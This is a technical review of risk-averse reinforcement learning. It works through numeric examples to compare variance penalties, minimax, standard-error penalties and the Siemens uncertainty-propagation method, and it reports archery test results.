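Researchers who study financial risk call a risk measure coherent if it meets a few conditions that they agree a sensible measure should meet. Patel and Ruszczyński apply four such conditions to the value of the next state in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026). They state the conditions for costs, and the table below restates them for rewards.

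| Condition | Meaning | Score with φ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An action that pays at least as much in every case never scores lower | Fails |
| Translation | Adding 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the score | Fails, adds 10φ |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every outcome doubles the score | Fails, since the variance quadruples |
| Convexity | A mixture of two gambles scores at least the weighted average of their scores | Holds |

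The worst-case criterion meets all four. The score fails positive homogeneity, which is the problem with dollars and cents, and monotonicity, which is more serious. At φ = 0.5, the station fares score 5 − 18 = −13, the same as a certain loss of 26. The agent would rather pay 25 than wait at a station where no passenger in its sample paid less than 7. The exponential utility that the score approximates never values a gamble below its lowest outcome. With the matching λ of 2, it values these fares at about 7.1. The score goes wrong because the approximation holds only when λ times the spread of the rewards is small, which it is not here.

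Law objects that variance counts good surprises as risk in the same way as bad ones, and García and Fernández (2015) repeat the objection in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The example illustrates this, because the whole penalty at the station is due to a single passenger who paid more than the others. Both works also warn that variance can understate the danger of a very harmful but very rare event.

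These results weaken Karakoulas's claim that minimax is the most risk-averse strategy. On the same four fares, the station's value would be 7 under Heger's criterion, far higher than under Karakoulas's score at φ = 0.5. As φ approaches 0, Karakoulas's score ranks actions by variance alone rather than turning into Heger's criterion. A certain loss of 100 then ranks above an equal chance of winning 10 or 12, whereas Heger's criterion would favor the gamble because its worst outcome is better.

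Monotonicity and translation also matter for learning. Patel and Ruszczyński point out that a score with both properties, such as the average or the minimum, doesn't amplify errors in the next-state values, so repeated discounted updates converge to a single solution. This argument doesn't apply to Karakoulas's score, and he gives no other proof that his update converges.

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent has one state and one action. The action pays 20 for certain, and then the task either ends or returns to the same state, with equal probability. If the state is worth v, the next value is 0 or v, with a mean of v/2 and a variance of v²/4. At φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.988, v must satisfy

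v = 10 + 0.988 × (v/4 − v²/8)

Two values of v solve the equation, 6.45 and −12.55. If the agent starts at 0 and repeatedly replaces v with the right-hand side, it gets 10, then 0.12, then 10.03, and continues to alternate between about 0.1 and 10. A smaller learning rate would damp these jumps and bring the estimate to 6.45. But from any start below −12.55, the estimate would fall without limit at any learning rate. The risk-neutral equation for the same problem has one solution, 39.5, and the estimate converges to it from any start.

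### A shorter horizon

The failure of translation has a consequence for how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose nothing is random, so all variances are 0. The update then converges to

q = φr₀ + γφ × (next q) = φ × [r₀ + (φγ)r₁ + (φγ)²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in successive steps. The φ in front of the brackets applies to every option equally and changes no choice. Inside them, the discount factor has become φγ. With Karakoulas's settings this is 0.5 × 0.988 = 0.494.

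A discount factor of 0.988 gives a reward ten steps ahead 89% of the weight of an immediate one, while 0.494 gives it less than 0.1%. If an agent has a risk-free choice between 1 now and 3 in two steps, it would wait with a factor of 0.988, since the later reward is worth 2.93, but take the 1 with a factor of 0.494, since the later reward is then worth only 0.73.

In a rough calculation, the value of c with the lowest discounted cost is about −0.7 for a discount factor of 0.988 and about −1.5 for 0.494. This assumes that the four parameters are at the middle of their ranges, the shock raises x₁ and x₃ equally, and there is no variance penalty. The lower discount factor favors a stronger action against the shock because it gives less weight to the later overshoot. The reported policy of −0.69 matches the result for 0.988. The variance penalty might have pulled c back from −1.5, because a stronger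 action makes the results more variable, or the program might have differed from the printed equations. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

The effect also makes φ hard to interpret as a measure of caution. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the weight on variance relative to the mean from 1/9 to 1, but also cuts φγ from 0.889 to 0.494, so a change in behaviour could come from either. Subtracting (1 − φ)/φ times the variance from the full mean, instead of weighting both terms, avoids the problem. Both versions choose the same action in a single decision, but when the agent uses the score repeatedly, only the version with the full mean leaves the discount factor unchanged.

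### Variance of each step and variance of the total

An operator who worries about risk usually cares about the total at the end of a shift. Robust Q-learning penalises the variance of the immediate reward and, separately, the variance of the next state's value. Suppose a taxi's first trip pays 7 or 19 with equal probability, and the second pays 19 after a 7 and 7 after a 19, because a long first trip leaves time only for a short second one. The driver always earns 26. With φ at 0.5 and γ close enough to 1 to ignore, the score is:

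- −11.5 for the first fare, which has a mean of 13 and a variance of 36;
- −1.25 for the next state, whose q-value is 9.5 or 3.5, with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 9.

The sum is −12.75, although a single certain payment of 26 would score 13. If the second fare instead always equals the first, the total is 14 or 38, with a variance of 144, but the score is still −12.75. The rule gives a guaranteed income and a large gamble the same score because it doesn't account for whether a bad reward now makes a good one later more likely.

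Penalising the variance of the total would fix this, but would require much more computation. García and Fernández cite a result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that maximising the mean minus the variance of the return in an MDP is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. The resulting policies can also be counterintuitive.

Gosavi and colleagues' version of Q-learning subtracts θ × (r − average)² from each reward r, where the average is the policy's long-run average reward and θ (theta) is the weight on variance. The agent measures all rewards against the same average, so rewards that are always 7 in one state and always 19 in another count as variable. Two fares that always add up to 26 still incur a penalty, however, because the method applies it to each reward separately.

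The test problem had two states with two actions in each, and therefore only four fixed policies, so the right answer could be computed separately. The policy with the highest average reward earned 11.04 per step with a variance of 287. At θ = 0.15, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.87, the algorithm found the best policy, which earned 8.63 with a variance of 31. Its average reward was 22% lower and its variance 89% lower. The largest reward in this problem was 68, so a Q-learning method based on exponential utility would have had to compute e^20.4, about 724 million, and multiplying by it repeatedly would have caused an overflow. The variance penalty avoids such large numbers, which is a practical argument for the approximation despite its defects.

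### Errors that the whole sample shares

A variance penalty measures only how much the sampled q-values differ from one another, so it misses any error they share. If all the q-values in a sample are 5 too high, perhaps because the agent has put unlike states into one cluster, their mean rises by 5 and their variance stays the same. The score then rises by 5φ, and the agent becomes more confident in a mistake. Karakoulas acknowledged this omission and planned to add a term for bias from estimation error.

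Errors that differ from state to state have two opposing effects. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 add 9 to S² on average, which lowers the score by 4.5 at φ = 0.5, while the optimizer's curse raises the value of the chosen candidate. These effects may not cancel out, so an agent could be too optimistic in one state and too cautious in another. Patel and Ruszczyński also find two biases with opposite signs in their own method. They use a second network, as van Hasselt uses a second table, to remove the bias that comes from choosing the best action, but the other bias remains.

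### Related work and later variance penalties

The 1995 paper cites three other works by Karakoulas. *A machine learning approach to planning for economic systems* (1993) deals with the field his control problem came from. *Robust reinforcement learning for continuous state and action spaces*, which he listed as in preparation, was to be the main account of robust Q-learning. The third, a technical report on cost-effective classification, applies Q-learning to problems such as medical diagnosis, where each test an agent orders costs money. He planned to try his exploration method on such problems next.

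Later researchers used similar penalties, but they seem to have got the idea elsewhere. Law devotes a section to variance penalties in reinforcement learning, as do García and Fernández. Both sections trace the idea to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, and neither mentions Karakoulas. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a penalty closer to Karakoulas's. It subtracts λ times a variance from the full Q-value, without a φ in front. The variance is taken across several separately trained value estimators, so the penalty reflects how much they disagree about one action. This disagreement is closer to the sampling error Karakoulas described than the spread he actually penalised is.

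His assumption that the agent can draw many next states for the same action is now also standard in theoretical work, where it is called a generative model. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) use it in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* to study how many samples an agent needs to learn values and policies under a family of risk measures that includes a mean-variance criterion.

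Patel and Ruszczyński also draw several next states, but they replace the variance with the worst value in the sample. With two draws, the expected worst value is the mean minus half the expected distance between the draws. For a station where three in four passengers pay 7 and the rest pay 19, two draws differ 37.5% of the time, always by 12, so the deduction is 2.25 from a mean of 10, and the station is worth 7.75. Unlike the variance penalty, this deduction never lowers the value below the lowest fare, and changing from dollars to cents multiplies it by 100.

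## Three actions ranked under every setting

A single choice between three actions is enough to show how these criteria differ. The agent chooses once, and no further state follows.

| Action | Payoffs | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 6 or 10, equal chance | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gamble | 0 or 20, equal chance | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

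A risk-neutral agent picks Gamble, which has the highest mean. An agent using Heger's minimax criterion picks Middle, which has the best worst-case payoff. With a variance penalty, the choice depends on how much weight the designer gives to variance.

### From Safe to Gamble as φ rises

Karakoulas's score, φ × mean − (1 − φ) × variance, can put any of the three actions first:

| φ | Safe | Middle | Gamble | Choice |
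|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −45 | Safe |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | −12 | Middle |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 7.88 | 8.9 | Gamble |

We can find where the choice changes by dividing each score by φ and writing p for (1 − φ)/φ, the penalty per unit of variance. The scores become 5 for Safe, 8 − 4p for Middle and 10 − 100p for Gamble. Safe and Middle tie at p = 0.75, or φ = 0.571. Middle and Gamble tie at p = 2/96, or φ = 0.980. An agent with φ = 0.95 may look almost risk-neutral, but it still chooses Middle over Gamble.

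### Choosing an action that always pays less

Below φ = 0.571, the agent chooses Safe even though Middle dominates it, giving a reward at least 1 higher whatever happens. This is the same failure of monotonicity as with the station fares. Minimax would choose Middle, so the low end of the φ scale is not minimax.

The mistake arises because the variance penalty applies to payoffs above the mean as well as those below it. Cutting Middle's higher payoff from 10 to 7 would lower its mean to 6.5 and its variance to 0.25. At φ = 0.5, its score would rise from 2 to 3.125, so the agent would now prefer it to Safe, which scores 2.5, even though the change only made Middle worse.

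*Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses a paradox that the insurance theorist Karl Borch published in 1969. One lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 and another pays 45 or −5, each with equal chance. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. Someone who looked only at the means and variances might be indifferent between the tickets, although the second is plainly better. An agent using Karakoulas's score would be indifferent at φ = 0.976 and would prefer the worse ticket at any lower setting.

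Borch concluded that nobody should take such rankings seriously. Johnstone and Lindley think his proof shows less than that, because a person could still reasonably be indifferent between other gambles with the same means and variances. They also discuss Baron's reply that ranking by mean and variance alone implies a quadratic utility function. One example is 2ax − x², which rises until the payoff x reaches a and then falls. With a = 7, payoffs of 5, 6 and 10 have utilities of 45, 48 and 40. Middle then has an average utility of 44, which is below Safe's 45. The preference for Safe is consistent, but only for someone who would rather have 5 than 10. Karakoulas's score doesn't have exactly this form, but it has the same fault.

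*Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repairs the variance penalty, starting from a different way of computing the mean minus p times the variance. An imagined adversary chooses weights on the outcomes, averaging 1, to minimize the weighted payoff plus a penalty for weights far from 1. These weights can be negative. At φ = 0.5, Middle's payoff of 6 gets a weight of 5 and its payoff of 10 gets a weight of −3, so raising the 10 lowers the value.

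An earlier repair by Maccheroni and colleagues forbids negative weights, which has the same effect as capping high payoffs before computing the score. At φ = 0.5 the cap for Middle is 7, and Middle is worth as much as a guaranteed payoff of 6.25. As φ falls further, the cap approaches the worst payoff, so the value of Middle approaches 6 and that of Gamble approaches 0. The repaired agent picks Gamble above φ = 0.980 and Middle below it, and its most cautious limit is minimax.

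The cap can make a better option tie with a worse one. Suppose one option has four equally likely payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has 1, 2, 3 and 5. The mean minus the variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the unrepaired rule ranks the worse option higher. The repair caps the payoffs of both options at 2.5, which makes them identical, so it ranks the two equally. Wang, Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every outcome a minimum positive weight, so that a higher payoff always raises an option's score.

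### Dividing the variance by the number of observations

The score can penalise the squared standard error, variance/n, instead of the variance of single payoffs. The agent then picks Safe below φ = 4/(4 + 3n) and Gamble above φ = 48/(48 + n).

| Observations of each action | Safe below φ = | Gamble above φ = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

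At φ = 0.5, the setting in Karakoulas's experiment, an agent that penalises the variance of payoffs picks Safe however much data it has. An agent that penalises the variance of the mean picks Middle with 2 to 47 observations of each action and Gamble with 49 or more.

These thresholds use the true means and variances, which a learning agent can only estimate. With four observations of each action, there is a 31% chance that Gamble has yielded 20 at most once. Its sample mean is then 0 or 5, so even a risk-neutral agent picks Middle. With 100 observations of each, a risk-neutral agent picks Middle about 2% of the time.

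Some penalties depend on the number of observations but not on the spread of payoffs. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study agents that make one choice from fixed data, picking the action with the highest sample mean plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that action. A negative α makes the agent cautious, and a positive α makes it optimistic. If every action has the same n, α does not affect the ranking. With α = −10 and four observations each, all three scores fall by 5 and Gamble stays first. If Safe and Middle have 100 observations each and Gamble has only four, the scores are 4, 7 and 5, and the agent picks Middle.

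In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, cautious, neutral and optimistic agents all come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result when judged by their largest expected loss over all problems, as long as α is not too large. The agents can differ greatly on individual problems, but no method is best on all of them, and the analysis gives no general proof that caution is best.

Caution compares better with optimism when there are many actions and the data cover only some of them. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for cautious and optimistic agents when a random subset of actions has unlimited data and the others have one observation each. With three actions, the cautious guarantee is better in at least two-thirds of cases. With ten actions, half of them with unlimited data, it is better in at least 99.6%. A cautious agent needs only one good action among those it knows well,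 whereas an optimistic agent needs enough data on the bad actions to rule them out.

### Rare losses

More data can make a minimax agent more cautious. Suppose Middle also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying −100. The probability that this loss never occurs is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.99, in 10 observations, about one half in 693, and 0.00005 in 10,000. Heger's agent will therefore probably start with Middle and switch to Safe once the loss has occurred.

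The rare loss lowers Middle's mean only from 8 to 7.89 but raises its variance from 4 to 15.6. An agent that penalises the variance of payoffs now picks Safe when φ is below 0.844, whereas without the loss the threshold was 0.571. If the chance of the loss were one in a million, the threshold would be 0.572. A minimax agent would still reject Middle after a single such loss.

### Rewards ten times larger

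The unit of reward matters, as it did for the fares in cents. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the thresholds from 0.571 and 0.980 to 0.930 and 0.998, so an agent with φ = 0.8 switches from Middle to Safe.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *An Alternative to Variance* that penalising the variance of the total return makes learning sensitive to large numbers, because the calculation squares the returns. A designer might shrink all rewards to avoid this, but the agent could then learn a different policy.

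The standard deviation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the rewards. Let ξ (xi) be the number of standard deviations that the agent subtracts from the mean. The scores are 5 for Safe, 8 − 2ξ for Middle and 10 − 10ξ for Gamble. In any unit, the agent picks Gamble when ξ is below 0.25, Middle when it is between 0.25 and 1.5, and Safe when it is above 1.5. At ξ = 1 the scores are 5, 6 and 0, which equal the worst payoffs because each payoff of Middle or Gamble lies one standard deviation from its mean. When ξ is above 1, the agent subtracts more from Middle and Gamble than their largest possible shortfall from the mean, and above 1.5 it again picks Safe, which Middle dominates.

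Luo and colleagues propose another measure that scales in proportion to the payoffs, the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent payoffs. It is 0 for Safe, 1 for Middle and 5 for Gamble. Subtracting it from the mean gives 5, 7 and 5, the same values as Patel and Ruszczyński's method with two draws. If the agent subtracts more than three times the deviation, it again prefers Safe to Middle.

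One advantage of the variance over the standard deviation is that it adds up over independent gambles. Committing to 100 independent rounds of the same action multiplies both the mean and the variance of the total by 100, so the choice at a given φ stays the same. The standard deviation grows only tenfold, so the ξ at which the agent stops choosing Gamble rises from 0.25 to 2.5.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that expected value is the only rule that respects dominance and values a sum of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values. The proof covers a class of gambles that includes some with no lowest payoff. When payoffs are bounded, as they are here, the worst-case criterion also has both properties.

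### The penalty as a worst case

The mean minus ξ standard errors is the lower end of a confidence interval that extends ξ standard errors either side of the mean. An agent that ranks actions by this number is therefore using minimax, but over the plausible values of each mean instead of single payoffs. With ξ = 2 and four observations of each action, the intervals are 6 to 10 for Middle and 0 to 20 for Gamble, so the agent picks Middle, as Heger's would. With 100 observations of each, the intervals are 7.6 to 8.4 for Middle and 8 to 12 for Gamble, so the agent picks Gamble.

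Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a case in which the lower end of the interval is a much better guide than the average. An agent has 1,000 actions that pay 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99 and has been tried 10,000 times. Each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.01 and has been tried once. At least one bad action will almost certainly have paid 1 on its only trial, and an agent that picks the highest average will choose it over the good action.

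Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds, at 95% confidence for each action, of about 0.98 for the good action and −0.22 for a bad one that gave a reward of 1. The cautious agent therefore picks the good action. The bound has to depend on the number of observations, because a single observation has no spread from which to calculate a standard error.

If every interval contains its action's true mean, the action with the highest lower end falls short of the best action by at most the full width of the best action's interval. In the three-action example with ξ = 2, this bound is 20 with four observations and 4 with 100, while the actual losses are 2 and 0. The bound is weak when the best action is also the most uncertain, as Gamble is here.

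The penalty can also be a worst case over probabilities. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, let an adversary change the weights of n observed results within a limited distance of equal weights. They work with losses, but the same argument applies to rewards with the signs reversed. Suppose Gamble has paid 0, 0, 20 and 20. At the limit corresponding to ξ = 1, the adversary moves the weights from 0.25 each to 0.375 on each 0 and 0.125 on each 20. The mean falls from 10 to 5, a drop of exactly one standard error.

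This works only until a weight reaches zero. In the example, that happens at ξ = 2, where the adversary has put all the weight on the zeros and the worst mean is 0. At ξ = 3 the formula gives −5, which no weighting of the observed payoffs could produce. Similarly, if Middle's observed payoffs are 6, 6, 10 and 10, its worst weighted mean is never below 6, but the formula puts it below Safe once ξ exceeds 3. The dominated choice therefore appears only at settings where the formula allows means that no weighting of the observed payoffs could produce.

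### More than one step

For a single choice, the agent needs only one interval for each action, but over many steps it matters how the errors combine. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a different action whose estimated mean is 8 and whose standard error is 1. If it subtracts two standard errors at every step, the total is 100 × 6 = 600. But if the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only 10, and subtracting two standard errors from 800 gives 780. Subtracting the penalty at each step amounts to assuming that all 100 estimates are two standard errors too high. This would be correct if the agent used the same estimate every time, because a single error would then affect every step.

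Buckman and colleagues say that applying a penalty at each step is equivalent to solving a robust MDP built from the data. The robust MDP's model set treats every state and action independently, so the solution can be too pessimistic in the same way as the plan for the taxi route with two congested stretches.

Penalising the variance of the total return causes a different problem. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) cites Sobel's 1982 result that variance doesn't suit policy iteration, a method that improves a policy state by state. Suppose the first step leads to one of two states with equal chance. Plan A always returns 5 in one state and 11 in the other, while plan B takes Middle in both. Within each state, the variance is 0 for plan A and 4 for plan B. Measured from the start, both plans have a mean of 8, but the variance is 9 for plan A and 4 for plan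 B. An agent that reduced the variance in each state would therefore choose plan A, which is riskier overall.

For a fixed policy, the variance is still easy to compute. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give linear equations for the mean return and the mean squared return, and the variance is the mean squared return minus the square of the mean.

### Choices by criterion, setting and amount of data

The table uses the true means and variances. For minimax, it assumes the agent has seen every payoff in the original example, and the last row shows the most likely choice with the rare loss.

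| Criterion | Setting | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | none | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Mean and variance of payoffs | φ = 0.2 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| | φ = 0.5 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| | φ = 0.8 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| | φ = 0.99 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Mean and variance of the mean | φ = 0.2 | Safe | Middle | Gamble |
| | φ = 0.5 | Middle | Gamble | Gamble |
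| | φ = 0.8 | Middle | Gamble | Gamble |
| Mean minus ξ standard deviations | ξ = 0.2 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| | ξ = 1 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| | ξ = 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Mean minus ξ standard errors | ξ = 0.2 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| | ξ = 2 | Middle | Gamble | Gamble |
| | ξ = 4 | Safe | Middle | Gamble |
| Minimax | none | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Minimax, 1 in 1,000 chance that Middle pays −100 | none | Middle | Middle | Safe |

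## Uncertainty-penalised Q-values in archery, canoe and gas turbine tests

Karakoulas's penalty stays in place however much data the agent has. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at Siemens developed a penalty that fades as the data accumulate. They wanted controllers for industrial plants, where experiments are expensive and an agent often has to learn from a fixed set of records. In 2008, Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ranking actions by

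score = Q − ξσ

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated Q-value. This error comes only from limited data, so with enough observations σ goes to 0 and the agent becomes risk-neutral.

### How errors pass through the Bellman iteration

The Siemens agent estimates the transition probabilities P̂ and the rewards R̂ from its records. It then runs the Bellman iteration, which repeatedly replaces each Q-value with the expected reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, until the Q-values converge. Each pass combines the probabilities, the rewards and the values from the previous pass, all of which are uncertain.

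Uncertainty propagation, a standard technique in statistics, calculates how errors in the inputs affect the result. It multiplies the variance of each input by the square of the result's sensitivity to that input. In the simpler of the two Siemens versions, from Hans and Udluft, the variance of Q(s, a) is the sum over all next states s′ of

[γP̂(s′)]² × variance of V(s′) + [R̂(s′) + γV(s′)]² × variance of P̂(s′) + P̂(s′)² × variance of R̂(s′)

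Suppose a taxi has made 26 trips from the station, 13 to the suburb and 13 to the airport. The estimated probabilities are both 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25/25) = 0.1. Both trips pay an estimated 5, with a standard error of 1. The suburb has an estimated value of 10 and the airport 20, each with a standard error of 2. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value is 0.5 × (5 + 9) + 0.5 × (5 + 18) = 18.5. The values contribute 1.62 to its variance, the probabilities 7.25 and the rewards 0.5, for a total of 9.37, so σ is 3.06.

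This calculation treats the errors in the two probabilities as independent, but if the suburb is more likely than estimated, the airport must be less likely by the same amount. The full version of the method, from 2008, uses a covariance matrix to track how all the errors vary together. This would reduce the contribution of the probabilities from 7.25 to 0.01 × (23 − 14)² = 0.81, and σ would fall to 1.71 if the other errors are independent.

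Ignoring covariances can also make σ too small. If the suburb and the airport both lead to the same poorly known district, their values are too high or too low together. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the two values would contribute 3.24 to the variance instead of 1.62.

Hans and Udluft accepted these errors because the full matrix is slow to update. For a problem with 100 states, the full version took about 1,100 seconds to compute a policy and the simpler one took 0.034 seconds. With 400 states, the full version needed too much time and memory to run, while the simpler one took 1.61 seconds.

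The initial uncertainties also matter, particularly when there are many states. If a problem has 100 states and an action has led to the same next state ten times out of ten, a prior that gives each possible next state a weight of one observation produces an estimate of only 11/110 = 0.1 for that transition. Hans and Udluft instead use a smaller total weight, equal to the number of next states an action usually has, and divide it evenly among all the states. If that number is 5, the estimate is 10.05/15 = 0.67.

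### The guarantee at ξ = 2

If the error in a Q-value follows a normal distribution, the true value exceeds Q − ξσ with a probability of 69% at ξ = 0.5, 84% at ξ = 1 and 97.7% at ξ = 2. Schneegass and colleagues call a policy that maximises the lower limit Q − ξσ "certain-optimal".

The guarantee applies to the expected return in the true environment, so a single run can still turn out much worse. Mannor's (2007) lecture slides, *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, use data from a mail-order company to show that model uncertainty can be substantial even in large datasets. Mannor and his co-workers divided the company's customers into 64 states and drew 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each. The estimated value per customer had a standard deviation of $2 between subsamples.

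Choosing the action with the highest lower limit can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose ten actions are equally good and their values are estimated equally precisely. Each lower limit at ξ = 2 is below the true value 97.7% of the time, but the highest of the ten, which the agent picks, is below it only 0.977¹⁰ = 79% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse again, and a Bayesian agent with a correct prior avoids it because its probabilities already account for how rare very good actions are.

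Schneegass and colleagues checked the method under these favourable conditions by sampling many small environments from the agent's own prior and weighting each by how well it explained the agent's data. The agent's calculated limits were close to the performance its policies achieved at the corresponding percentiles. An industrial user cannot be sure that the prior matches the real system.

### Applying the penalty only at the end

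The simplest way to use σ is inconsistent. It finds the risk-neutral policy first and then picks the action with the highest Q − ξσ in every state, but each Q-value and its σ are calculated for an agent that follows the risk-neutral policy from the next step on.

For example, suppose an agent can stop now for a certain 5 or continue to a second state, where it can choose between an action worth 10 with σ = 10 and an action worth exactly 8. The risk-neutral policy would take the first action, so continuing has a Q-value of 10 and a σ of 10 if γ is close to 1. At ξ = 1 its score is 0, and the agent stops. But if the agent had continued, it would have applied the same penalty in the second state and taken the certain 8, so it gets 3 less by stopping without avoiding any risk.

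The Siemens method therefore updates the policy after each pass of the iteration, choosing the action with the highest Q − ξσ in each state. The next pass computes Q and σ for this new policy. The Q-values remain ordinary expected returns, and the penalty affects only the choice of actions. However, the policy may now switch back and forth forever, for two reasons.

The first involves repeated errors. Suppose two actions, A and B, both give an estimated reward of 1 per step, with independent standard errors of 0.2, and both return the agent to the same state. With γ at 0.9, always taking A has an estimated value of 10. Any error in A's estimated reward recurs at every step, so σ is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Taking B once and A afterwards also has an estimated value of 10, but σ is 1.81 because part of the error is independent. At ξ = 1, B scores 8.19 and A scores 8, so the policy switches to B.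 On the next pass the scores are reversed, and the policy switches back to A.

The second reason also affects the simpler version of the method, which ignores the covariances behind the first. Suppose an agent can finish a task for an estimated reward of 10, with σ = 2, or wait for one step, which gives an estimated reward of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5. At ξ = 1, finishing scores 8. Waiting once and then finishing is worth 9.9 with σ = 1.87, so it scores 8.03, and the agent waits. But a policy that waits in this state will wait every time. Waiting forever is worth 9 and scores 7.85 under the simpler version, so the agent goes back to finishing and the cycle repeats.

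### Why a cautious agent may choose at random

In the first example, a policy that takes A and B with equal probability is also worth 10, but its σ is only 1.41. Its score at ξ = 1 is 8.59, higher than that of either action alone. Either reward could be an overestimate, so using both actions reduces the risk, as holding several shares does for an investor. Taking A and B in turn would work about as well, since the benefit comes from using both actions. Choosing at random never helps under Heger's criterion.

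Schneegass and colleagues change the policy gradually. All actions start with equal probability. On pass m, the method raises the probability of the best-scoring action by up to 1/m and lowers the others in proportion. The steps shrink, but their sum is infinite, so the policy can still reach any set of probabilities. The researchers state that this ensures convergence, but their printed proof covers only the ordinary Bellman iteration, and shrinking steps alone would not rule out cycles that keep getting slower.

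In their 2010 book chapter *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Schneegass, Hans and Udluft show how the policy changes with ξ in a problem with two states and two actions, where the agent had ten observations. The last column below shows what the risk-neutral policy would score at the same ξ. The chapter's results for negative ξ imply that this policy has a σ of 0.341.

| ξ | Chance of action 1 in state 1 | Chance of action 1 in state 2 | Score of the chosen policy | Score of the risk-neutral policy |
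|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 59% | 60% | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 57% | 52% | −0.66 | −0.94 |

The score falls by 0.254 between ξ = 3 and ξ = 4, which implies that the most cautious policies have a σ of about 0.25 and an expected return of about 0.35. Randomising has therefore cut the uncertainty by about a quarter and the expected return by about a sixth.

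### Whether a large ξ gives a worst-case policy

As ξ grows, only σ matters, and the agent looks for the least uncertain policy regardless of its return. Hans and Udluft remark that the method approaches a worst-case optimal policy as ξ increases, but this is wrong for Heger's worst case, for the same reason as with Karakoulas's score when φ is near 0.

The two-state problem shows the same tendency. As ξ rises, the policy moves towards an almost even mix of actions, which keeps σ low. There is no worst-case policy for it to approach, because the agent assumes that rewards are normally distributed and so have no lowest value.

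The remark is easier to defend for robust MDPs, because Q − ξσ approximates the worst case over a set of models, and this set grows with ξ. But when ξ is high enough, the set includes impossible models, with negative probabilities or rewards the environment can't produce.

### Archery: a rare hit on the edge

The archery test shows why caution can raise the average reward as well as protect against bad results. The target is a grid of 25 squares. The archer starts by aiming at the centre and can either shoot or move the aim by one square. A shot aimed at the centre hits with probability 0.5, falling to 0.06 at the corners. In the stochastic version, a move has a 25% chance of turning into another action. The agent learns from short, random episodes, so it has few records from the edge.

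If the agent has shot once from each of the 16 edge squares, there is a 95% chance that at least one shot hit. The square that shot came from then has an estimated hit rate of 100%, so a risk-neutral agent would leave the centre to shoot from there. Schneegass and colleagues call this the border phenomenon. They expect it in many industrial problems, because operators keep a plant near settings that already work well and rarely record what happens further away.

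A penalty corrects some of these mistakes. If an edge square has two hits in three shots and the centre has 12 in 25, their estimates are 0.67 (σ = 0.33) and 0.48 (σ = 0.10). For a single shot, the edge has the higher score at ξ = 0, but at ξ = 1 its score falls to 0.33, below the centre's 0.38. A square with two hits in two shots would still get a perfect score, because an estimator based on observed frequencies gives it a σ of 0.

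The table shows the average reward over 50 trials for each number of observations.

| Moves | Observations | ξ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
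| Deterministic | 100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | 500 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The best possible averages are 0.31 with stochastic moves and 0.50 with deterministic ones. With 500 observations and stochastic moves, setting ξ = 1 closed more than half the gap between the risk-neutral agent and the best policy. At ξ = 5 the agent earned only 0.04.

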